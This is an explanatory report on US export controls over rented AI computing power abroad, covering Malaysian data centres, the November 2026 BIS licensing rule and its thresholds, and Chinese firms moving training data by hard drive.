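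Malaysia has much more at stake than the AI business of a few Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, and China invested about 38 billion. Malaysia therefore has good reason to keep both as customers. After the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the Malaysian government told data-centre operators not to serve them.

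The industry also has drawbacks for people who live nearby. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that residents have protested against a data-centre complex in Johor, and that the state has banned two types of data centre that use especially large amounts of water. An official in Selangor, another Malaysian state, says such projects have brought "limited spillover" to the local economy.

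### Landlords and chip owners

The company that owns a data centre often doesn't own the chips inside it. A landlord such as DayOne provides the building, electricity and cooling, while a cloud company installs the servers and rents out their computing power. S&P estimates that the chips can cost one to four times as much as the building and its equipment (Malay Mail, *Malaysia's data centre boom may need over RM81.8b in funding, says S&P*, 2026).

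This makes the chip owner more vulnerable if a Chinese customer has to leave. The rating agency Fitch warns that chip owners may have to find new customers at lower prices, while long contracts protect landlords at first, according to The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*. But if the chip owners can't pay their rent, the landlords will eventually lose money too.

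Data centre operators have also borrowed heavily. Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026) reports that banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit, about $3.7 billion, in October 2026. The new US licence requirement followed a month later, and S&P then warned that falling rents and lost customers could make it harder for operators to repay their debts, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026).

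Operators with American customers are less exposed to US chip curbs. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* expect demand from Google, Amazon and Microsoft to protect many Malaysian construction firms. Datasection says demand is so strong that, if it had to replace Tencent, its data centre might stand idle for about a week at worst.

### The cancelled Oracle lease

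Tencent's largest foreign chip rental ended before the November rule took effect. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years. The chips were in several data centres in South-East Asia, and Tencent was to pay about 30% of the $7 billion price upfront, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026).

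The price works out at $1.60 per chip per hour, about a third less than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100 on a one-year contract. The comparison is rough because neither company has said which chips the lease covered. The leased computing power was equal to about 8% of ChinaTalk's total for rented computing power if the chips were H100s, and about 21% if they were B300s.

In early November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), a Reuters account carried by Business Standard, adds that officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had asked the company to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not verify the report, and Oracle and Tencent did not comment. The two governments had different reasons to object to the lease, so the cancellation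 is weak evidence of how much American pressure alone can achieve.

Nvidia was also pressing cloud companies, reportedly telling them to sell at least 51% of their capacity to customers from outside China, which would keep Chinese companies below the 50% level that BIS mentioned later that month. Infobae reports that ByteDance and Alibaba kept their large contracts. 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма под натиск*, also citing the Financial Times, says strong demand in South-East Asia had already raised prices, lengthened contracts and increased advance payments.

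### The allegation against Moonshot

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI of using restricted chips in Thailand. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and had accessed such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In the same post he accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation.

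News agencies reported the claims about chips differently. In the Reuters report, by Chiacu and colleagues, Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, lists acquiring servers and accessing servers in Thailand as separate claims. The difference matters because if Moonshot bought the servers, the seller needed a US licence wherever they went, but if it only rented time on another company's servers, the arrangement may have been lawful in July.

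Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House.

ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese companies were trained on Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk says the companies could have obtained the chips only by renting or smuggling them, but the analysis does not show which they did.

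### Renting compared with smuggling

For a Chinese developer, renting has practical advantages over buying smuggled chips. The smuggler in the CNAS report charged about $50,000 per H100. At SemiAnalysis's price, the same money would rent an H100 for almost two and a half years, and the cloud company would maintain it. This comparison is rough because the dates and contracts differ. The main disadvantage of renting is that the developer can lose access at any time, whereas American officials cannot reach a server in a Chinese warehouse.

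That disadvantage for the developer is the main argument for allowing rentals. The chips stay in places that inspectors can visit, and their owner can cut a customer off. Tan adds that the US government can collect intelligence on foreign customers from American cloud companies, and that the threat of cutting off access gives it leverage in negotiations with China. The government can use that threat only once, and doing so may push China to speed up its own chipmaking.

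How much the United States could learn from rentals is uncertain. Cloud companies could monitor what customers run, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. The legal power Tan describes applies to American providers, but Datasection is Japanese. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American intelligence agencies have less access to them.

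Cutting off a customer stops future training, but the customer keeps any weights it has already downloaded. Supporters of controls argue that it makes little sense to keep a chip out of China while letting a Chinese company use it remotely. Tan accepts that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, still require physical access to chips, but says rented chips are good enough to train advanced models and analyse intelligence.

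Renting is safer than smuggling only if the chips stay in the data centre, and US investigators doubt that Megaspeed's chips did. A small cloud company with a large order may have a real Chinese customer waiting to rent the chips, or it may plan to send them to China. When reports of its $2.5 billion plan with ByteDance appeared, Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. To tell whether such an order is for renting or smuggling, a server maker would need to see the data centre and its electricity supply, and keep checking after delivery.

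## The US licensing rule on rented computing power

Since 19 November 2026, companies that supply advanced chips to foreign data centres have had to find out who will use them remotely. BIS imposed this duty through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

The rule's end-use control applies to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another restricted country. The rule also has a destination control, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use.

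BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. BIS still has to decide on the licence applications.

### How the data-centre control works

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers chips or servers to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country.

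Suppose an operator in Japan wants to buy 2,000 H100s from an American server maker and rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shenzhen.

1. The server maker asks the operator who its customers are and who owns or controls them. It has to keep the answers in case BIS wants to see them.
2. The developer's 1,000 H100s would supply about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, so the server maker needs a licence before it ships anything.
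3. If the operator refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt or get a licence.
4. If the operator says that all its customers are Japanese, and nothing suggests otherwise, the server maker can ship without a licence. It must warn the operator that renting more than the limit to Chinese companies later would require one.
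5. If the operator later signs a contract with the Shenzhen developer, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan, and the operator itself needs a licence.

The last step extends the control to chips already in place when the rule took effect. WilmerHale points out that the control applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that it makes no exception for American companies' data centres abroad.

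A developer can't avoid the control by having another company rent the chips, because the control covers computing power provided "to or for" a company from a restricted country. Holland & Knight explains that "for" includes a customer elsewhere that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf or supplies that company with one. If the Japanese operator rents to a firm in Tokyo, it needs to know where that firm's models go. A server maker two steps further back in the supply chain has to rely on what the operator finds out.

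Chinese companies can't easily avoid the rule by selling off a subsidiary, although a sale would get around the usual ultimate-parent test. BIS now expects data centres to check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes BIS as saying the check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

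It is less clear whether a licence is needed if the check finds a Chinese investor with some control but the ultimate parent is elsewhere. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering any company under Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control, which would make this test stricter than the one for buying chips.

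### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS did not convert its limit into hardware. The National Law Review article gives approximate figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
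| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This limit is low by industry standards. Four racks would cost between $12 million and $14 million, at the $3.1 million to $3.45 million per rack reported in earlier deals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this limit. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s need only about one megawatt.

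To see how large a model someone could train below the limit, we can convert TPP back into operations. Dividing by the bit length gives the number of operations per second, in trillions. For 16-bit arithmetic:

**12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second**

Chips can't sustain that theoretical peak, and 40% of it is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. A run of 90 days lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so:

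**7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations**

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. A developer just below the limit could do about a ninth of that work in 90 days. It would need more than two years to do all of it, or a little over one year with 8-bit arithmetic throughout at the same utilisation.

The limit allows less training on the newest chips than on older ones. When a chip can work at several precisions, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. For the B300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. At 8 bits, a B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, although its TPP is 3.4 times as high. A customer with 222 B300s, one fewer than the number in the table, would have about as much 8-bit computing power as one with 555 H100s.

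The limit is a much greater obstacle to training leading models than to using them. Together, 757 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold about ten copies of the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 16 bits, though the chips also need memory for their calculations. A company that already has a large model could use these chips to adapt it or run it for a modest number of customers.

Most of the rentals that journalists have reported far exceed the limit. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia were B200s, they totaled about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would total 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the limit.

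### Whose use counts

The limit seems to apply to the combined access of all customers from restricted countries. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access these companies receive at a data centre or across a linked group of data centres. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from one operator, they would have 15.8 million TPP in total, and the operator's suppliers would need a licence.

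The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) instead refers to access for "a company", which could suggest that each customer has its own limit. The combined reading fits better with a control on what the data centre provides, and an operator would take a considerable risk by assuming that the limit applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster lists how BIS adds up computing power among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments.

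Neither reading adds up what one customer rents from separate operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and have 7,000 in total, while each data centre provided only 11.1 million TPP. But BIS treats data centres as one if they share computing work over a network, even without a dedicated physical connection. To use all 7,000 chips for a single training run, the developer would have to link the data centres, which would probably take the group over the limit.

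Splitting the chips would work better for jobs where they don't need to communicate with each other, such as running copies of a finished model in different places. BIS could respond by telling a company directly that particular shipments need a licence, but it would first have to find out that one customer was behind all the contracts.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider using separate chips for customers from restricted countries. This can reduce an operator's exposure and could make its total easier to calculate, but it doesn't raise the limit.

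### The five countries

Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have no threshold like the one for remote access, so even a single H100 server for a Malaysian university needs a licence unless an exception applies. Jones Day reports that BIS considers these countries to present "an unacceptable risk of diversion". The four in South-East Asia had regularly been among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, and the National Law Review links this mainly to data centres built to serve China.

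In its case-by-case reviews, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. An honest buyer could have trouble getting a licence because of its government's record. A&O Shearman notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so buyers can't count on moving their orders to a neighbouring country for long.

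The exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries depends on suppliers reporting each month the type and number of chips, their TPP and their destination. BIS will therefore get regular figures on American companies' chips in Johor, which outsiders have had to estimate from satellite images and press reports.

This exemption covers only the destination control. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Johor with chips without a licence, but its supplier needs one if the company will rent more than 12 million TPP of that computing power to ByteDance. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the chips whether or not it rents to ByteDance, which gives American companies an advantage even when both serve only Malaysian customers.

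### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the rule's new provisions, while Jones Day and A&O Shearman list only the other five countries. The requirement seems to be an old one that BIS moved to a different part of the regulations.

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gets some of the most favourable terms in the EAR (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration*, 2026). The Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. BIS still kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going there, except for the UAE government and approved companies.

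At that time, the UAE requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was enforcing only for some countries and for companies from restricted countries. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November, the UAE requirement would have ended too unless BIS kept it as a separate provision. That would explain why some lawyers saw a new provision and others did not mention one.

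The companies that no longer need licences include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to the Gulf Times. Two Emirati AI companies, presumably G42 and Core42, must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The July rule did not exempt any approved company from end-use controls, so although G42 can import chips without a licence, it would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

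### Gaps in the rule

Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. The data-centre control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Texas. A Shenzhen developer could rent 100,000 chips there without a licence under this control. This looks like a large gap in a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese developers, though American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas and order its owner to cut a customer off.

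BIS deliberately created a second gap. Computing power doesn't count if customers use it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content based on information such as a user's past behaviour. Online shops and video platforms depend on these systems, and ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the exemption. To qualify, the system can't generate new content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS.

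Chips that recommend videos in the morning can train a chatbot in the afternoon. BIS requires the system to be both designed and used exclusively for recommendations, so a single chatbot training run would break the condition. The operator would have to monitor what its customers run to notice this, and cloud companies generally say they don't do so. The report to BIS at least records a specific claim, which investigators can later compare with emails and computer logs.

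Enforcement relies heavily on what foreign data centres find out about their customers. The presumption of knowledge gives operators a reason to disclose this information, since an operator that says nothing may be unable to buy chips. It is less effective against an operator that lies. In the alleged smuggling schemes, buyers used false records and websites to deceive suppliers, and an operator could similarly falsify its customer list. A false list may be harder to detect than a missing server because an inspector would find every chip where it should be.

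A server maker also judges the sale on what it knows at the time. If the operator takes on a Chinese customer a year later, the operator is legally required to get a licence, but it may be a foreign company with no property in the United States. BIS's main leverage is that most operators want to buy newer chips, so a company that expects to grow has far more to lose than one that plans to rent out its current chips until they wear out.

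BIS can also approve rentals of any size. It reviews applications under the data-centre control case by case. BIS would start from a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wanted to import B300s, but not if a data centre in Japan wanted to rent the same chips to that company. This makes some sense because the chips would stay where the United States could still have them switched off. Case-by-case review also lets the government trade approvals for concessions from China. The effect on Chinese developers will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants.

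### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

Operators that were providing "significant" computing power to companies from restricted countries before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. ChinaTalk has reported that BIS now takes much longer to process applications. BIS gave shipments already on their way only 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

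Datasection's data centre near Osaka, where Tencent is the only user, is probably one of the clearest cases. The data-centre control applies in Japan even though it is not one of the five countries, and Tencent's tens of thousands of Blackwell chips exceed the limit many times over. If a licence doesn't arrive, Datasection may end the agreement and find another customer.

Morrison Foerster quotes the penalty for a data centre that fails to obtain a licence: it will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its supply of chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition an operator would break by carrying on without a licence, and does not define "significant" here, although the term appears to mean more than 12 million TPP.

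The missing prohibition is a problem for BIS because the control covers a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one, and an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips has not obviously changed anything. The operator might conclude that it is breaking no law, yet still stop serving the customer because it depends on access to Nvidia's next chips.

### Whether BIS has the authority

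BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. Its authority over data centres depends on whether renting out a chip's computing power can count as one of these.

BIS bases its position on the EAR's concept of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move. If a data centre in Osaka stops serving Japanese firms and starts serving a Chinese one, its chips have a new end use. On this view, BIS is regulating the use of a chip already subject to its rules, much as it does when someone uses a civilian machine to make weapons.

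WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It argues that BIS appears to claim power over a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, although BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict remote access to chips through cloud services. It is hard to see why BIS needed the bill if it already had this power.

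BIS could reply that agencies often ask for clearer powers when they believe they already have enough. The bill has had some support from both parties, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A law that covered remote access directly could also apply to chips inside the United States.

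BIS's case looks strongest for the controls on new shipments. A server maker that ships new chips to Japan is plainly exporting them, and BIS has often made licences depend on what a buyer will do with an item. An operator's decision to take on a new customer is harder to describe as a transfer, and its decision to keep an existing one is harder still. A court could therefore uphold the controls on new shipments but reject the 90-day requirement.

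### The claim about the 2023 rule

BIS also says that some of these rentals had needed a licence for years. Since November 2023, its rules have required one for advanced chips exported "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. BIS now says "for" always included exports on such a company's behalf, such as when the company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

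This older control has no TPP limit, so staying below 12 million TPP doesn't guarantee compliance. The table shows how both controls apply to a foreign data centre that rents H100s to one Chinese company.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP provided | New control | Older control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.9 million | No licence | Licence |
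| 1,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Licence | No licence |

The National Law Review article ridicules the idea that the ban had always been in place, noting that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster is milder, calling BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable".

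In BIS's favour, "for" is broader than "to". If a company builds a data centre because one Chinese customer has agreed to rent all of it, the chips it buys are in practice for that customer. This reasoning is weaker when the customer signs up after the chips arrive, because the seller may not have known who would use them.

BIS's own conduct gave companies good reason to read the requirement more narrowly. Its May 2025 warning about AI training for military purposes would have been an odd way to deal with large rentals if many were illegal regardless of purpose. The approval that Datasection says it received from the Commerce Department also supports the narrower reading.

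For about a year, companies also could not be sure that the requirement was in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved much of this requirement into a new worldwide one in January 2025. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters did not know whether the older requirement had gone too. BIS gave clear guidance only in May 2026, when it confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply companies from restricted countries anywhere in the world.

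A company with a past rental above 50% now has to decide whether to report it. Reporting might reduce the penalty, but it would give BIS evidence of conduct the company may believe was lawful. If the company does not report the rental, BIS may learn about it from someone else.

### The response so far

Companies have had little time to respond, and much of the public commentary has come from their lawyers. Holland & Knight tells companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries, while Morrison Foerster advises them to consider raising concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

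Malaysia has accepted a related American measure, the Entity List restrictions on Megaspeed and six other companies. The US expects more of Malaysia under the new rule, because BIS will consider the country's cooperation on enforcement each time a Malaysian company applies for chips.

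## Moving training data by drive and by network

The November 2026 rule limits who can use advanced chips abroad, but it doesn't restrict the data that customers send to those chips. A Chinese developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia still has to move its training data there, and flying a large data set over on drives can be faster than sending it over a network.

### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

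In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded their data onto the servers, planning to train a model there and take it back to China. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in the Wall Street Journal, in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, without naming the company.

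Engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. They chose hard drives because they thought sending so much data over the internet could take months.

The company had used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Later that year Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using their chips, and the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. In 2024 the engineers had put all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they used four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

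Under American law, the drives mattered less than the servers. US rules mostly allowed the rental in March 2025, but they probably would not allow it now. If the 300 servers held eight H100s each, they provided about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit in the November 2026 rule. Renting through the Malaysian entity would make no difference if the data centre knew that the entity's ultimate parent was Chinese.

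Malaysia's trade ministry responded in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken local law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to The Star's *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips* (2025). The ministry offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods they control, but said data centres in Malaysia were free to make their own commercial decisions. Beijing replied that Chinese companies must follow local law and that nobody should coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

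Malaysia has since tightened its rules on chips, but none of the new measures would stop an engineer from bringing in a suitcase of hard drives full of training data. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but in November 2026 it still did not require data centres to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. By the end of that month the government had told operators with advanced chips to follow the new American rules, The Rakyat Post reports.

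### 80 terabytes or 4.8 petabytes

Accounts of the trip differ by a factor of 60 on how much data the engineers carried. The Journal wrote that "The drives contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all 60 drives together. Kamel (2025), in *MITI Looking Into Reports Of Chinese AI Model Training In Malaysia*, reads it that way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* puts 80 terabytes on each drive, for a total of 4,800 terabytes (4.8 petabytes). The claim that the engineers moved petabytes spread to other outlets, including TechRadar, whose headline appears in OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*.

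The larger figure is very unlikely because it would require each drive to hold 80 terabytes, and the biggest hard disks on sale in early 2025 held less than half that. Some solid-state drives for data centres held more, but they were far more expensive, and the Journal describes ordinary hard drives. If the total was 80 terabytes, each drive held about 1.3 terabytes, which even a cheap portable drive can store.

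The Journal could instead have meant 80 terabytes per suitcase, or 320 terabytes in all. That would be 5.3 terabytes per drive, which a drive can hold, but this reading fits the wording less well.

The engineers' 80 terabytes of data may have been a fairly modest data set, because it consisted of spreadsheets, images and video clips, and video takes up much more space than text. The same space would hold about 20 trillion tokens of English text, at about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word). Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens to train its Llama 3 models in 2024.

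### When a flight is faster than a cable

Storage is measured in bytes and network speed in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so:

**transfer time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second**

For 80 terabytes (80 trillion bytes) at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) a second:

**80,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days**

The table gives the times for all three volumes, assuming that the connection keeps up its full speed throughout.

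| Connection speed | 80 terabytes | 320 terabytes | 4.8 petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 74 days | 296 days | 12 years |
| 1 gigabit a second | 7.4 days | 30 days | 444 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | 18 hours | 3 days | 44 days |

The smaller volume would therefore have taken months to send online, as the engineers feared, if they could count on only about 100 megabits a second between Beijing and Malaysia. That speed is plausible for an ordinary international connection shared with many other users. At a reliable gigabit a second, the transfer would have taken about a week.

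Copying data to and from drives takes time too. A hard drive that copies 150 megabytes a second needs about two and a half hours to write 1.3 terabytes, and about as long to read them back at the other end. Engineers can write the whole data set in two and a half hours if they connect all 60 drives at once, but filling the drives one after another would take six days. This may be why the company used 60 drives, when four large ones would have held the 80 terabytes.

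If the whole trip takes three days, including copying, the flight and setup, flying 80 terabytes of data on drives is equivalent to sending it over a connection of about 2.5 gigabits a second. Flying is faster only when the available connection is slower than that.

Delay is expensive if the company is already paying for the servers. At the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100, 2,400 chips cost about $135,000 a day. Waiting 7.4 days for the data would waste about $1 million, and waiting 74 days about $10 million. The company could avoid much of this by sending the data before the lease starts, but it would need storage near the chips.

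The Journal's article gives speed as the only reason for using drives. Tom's Hardware adds that a long online transfer might attract attention. But drives might attract attention too, since the engineers were worried about customs.

A fast private line makes more sense for companies that train abroad all the time. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained some of their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. A company with a permanent cluster there can leave its data in place and send only additions. At 100 megabits a second, one terabyte of new data takes about 22 hours to send. At that speed, the four engineers could have sent the several hundred gigabytes they brought home, including the model's weights, over the network in less than a day.

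### Laws on sending data abroad

The EAR covers some information, mainly technical knowledge about controlled items, but it doesn't generally cover a Chinese company's own pictures and spreadsheets. China, the United States and the European Union (EU) also have laws on sending data abroad. These mostly concern privacy and national security, and they don't apply to data just because it is used to train a model.

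| | What the law covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| China | Personal information, and data the authorities classify as "important" | Official security assessment above 1 million people a year, or 10,000 for sensitive information; any amount of important data |
| United States | Sensitive personal data on Americans and data related to the US government, when China or five other countries could get access | From 100 people for human genomes to 100,000 for personal identifiers; none for government-related data |
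| European Union | Any information about an identifiable person | None |

Only the Chinese law would normally apply to a trip from Beijing to Malaysia. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) set the thresholds for personal information in the table, and the count restarts each January. Most companies that send non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people need no approval. Those that send it on 100,000 to 1 million people, or send sensitive information on fewer than 10,000, must sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate. Important data needs an assessment whatever the amount, according to Deloitte's *cross border data flow regulations*. However, a company can treat its data as unimportant unless the authorities have told it otherwise or publicly classified the data as important.

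Beijing has looser limits for AI training data sent from its free-trade zone. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2025 list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, requires an assessment when audio or images contain sensitive information on at least 50,000 people, or when text contains such information on at least 100,000. Its section on AI training data doesn't cover video.

The same section classifies some of a developer's work as important data, including the source code of AI algorithms when it is sensitive and valuable to the industry's competitiveness. A Beijing company could therefore need permission to send its training code to Malaysia even if it needs none for the text or pictures used in training.

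Most code, fiction, mathematics problems and product photographs contain little or no personal information, and nobody has classified them as important. A copy of much of the Chinese web is a harder case because it would name millions of people, so a cautious developer would remove names and contact details or apply for approval. Huang and Lin don't report what was in the engineers' spreadsheets, so we can't tell whether that trip needed an assessment.

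China may become stricter with its largest internet companies. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* describes a draft that would require major platforms to keep personal data in data centres vetted by the state.

The US Justice Department's rule applies when Americans give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to certain kinds of data. Its thresholds depend on how sensitive the data is:

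- more than 100 people for human genomes;
- more than 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric data, or 1,000 devices for precise location data;
- more than 10,000 for health or financial data;
- more than 100,000 for linked identifiers, such as a name together with a device number.

The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or anonymised. When Americans sell such data to buyers in other countries, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries. An American hospital therefore can't sell 20,000 patients' scans to an AI company in Shenzhen, directly or through a Malaysian dealer. But the rule doesn't cover information that is already lawfully public, and ordinary text, images and code fall outside its categories.

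EU law is the broadest of the three. The General Data Protection Regulation allows even one person's data to leave the EU only if the destination has adequate protection or the parties provide safeguards, usually by contract. Remote access counts as a transfer. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, largely because the company had not shown that European users' data was properly protected when staff in China accessed it. TikTok is contesting the decision.

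Unlike the American rule, the EU regulation also covers personal information that is already public, so it can apply to the names on a scraped web page. It does not cover anonymous text, code that names nobody or pictures without identifiable people. It mainly binds organisations that operate in the EU, or that sell to people there or monitor them, and European regulators would struggle to enforce a decision against a company in Shenzhen with no European business.

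### What a control on training data could achieve

Suppose Malaysia banned Chinese companies from bringing in training data for large models, and customs officers seized the 60 drives. The company would still have the originals in Beijing. It could copy them onto new drives in a few hours and send someone else, or it could send the data over the network. At $135,000 a day for idle servers, the seizure might cost it several hundred thousand dollars, which would hardly stop a project of this size.

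Officers would also struggle to tell which drives to seize. Encrypted data looks like random numbers to anyone without the key, so an encrypted training set looks the same as a company's encrypted accounts. Officers could demand the password or hold every traveller with a large encrypted drive, but that would also affect banks, film crews and hospitals. Developers could also switch to sending the data over encrypted network connections.

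A developer may not need to bring data from China. Much training text comes from the public web, which a program running in Malaysia can collect directly. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes huge archives of web pages that anyone can download. A control on data leaving China would then mainly affect what the developer had added, such as its own users' records or the work its staff had done to clean and label the data.

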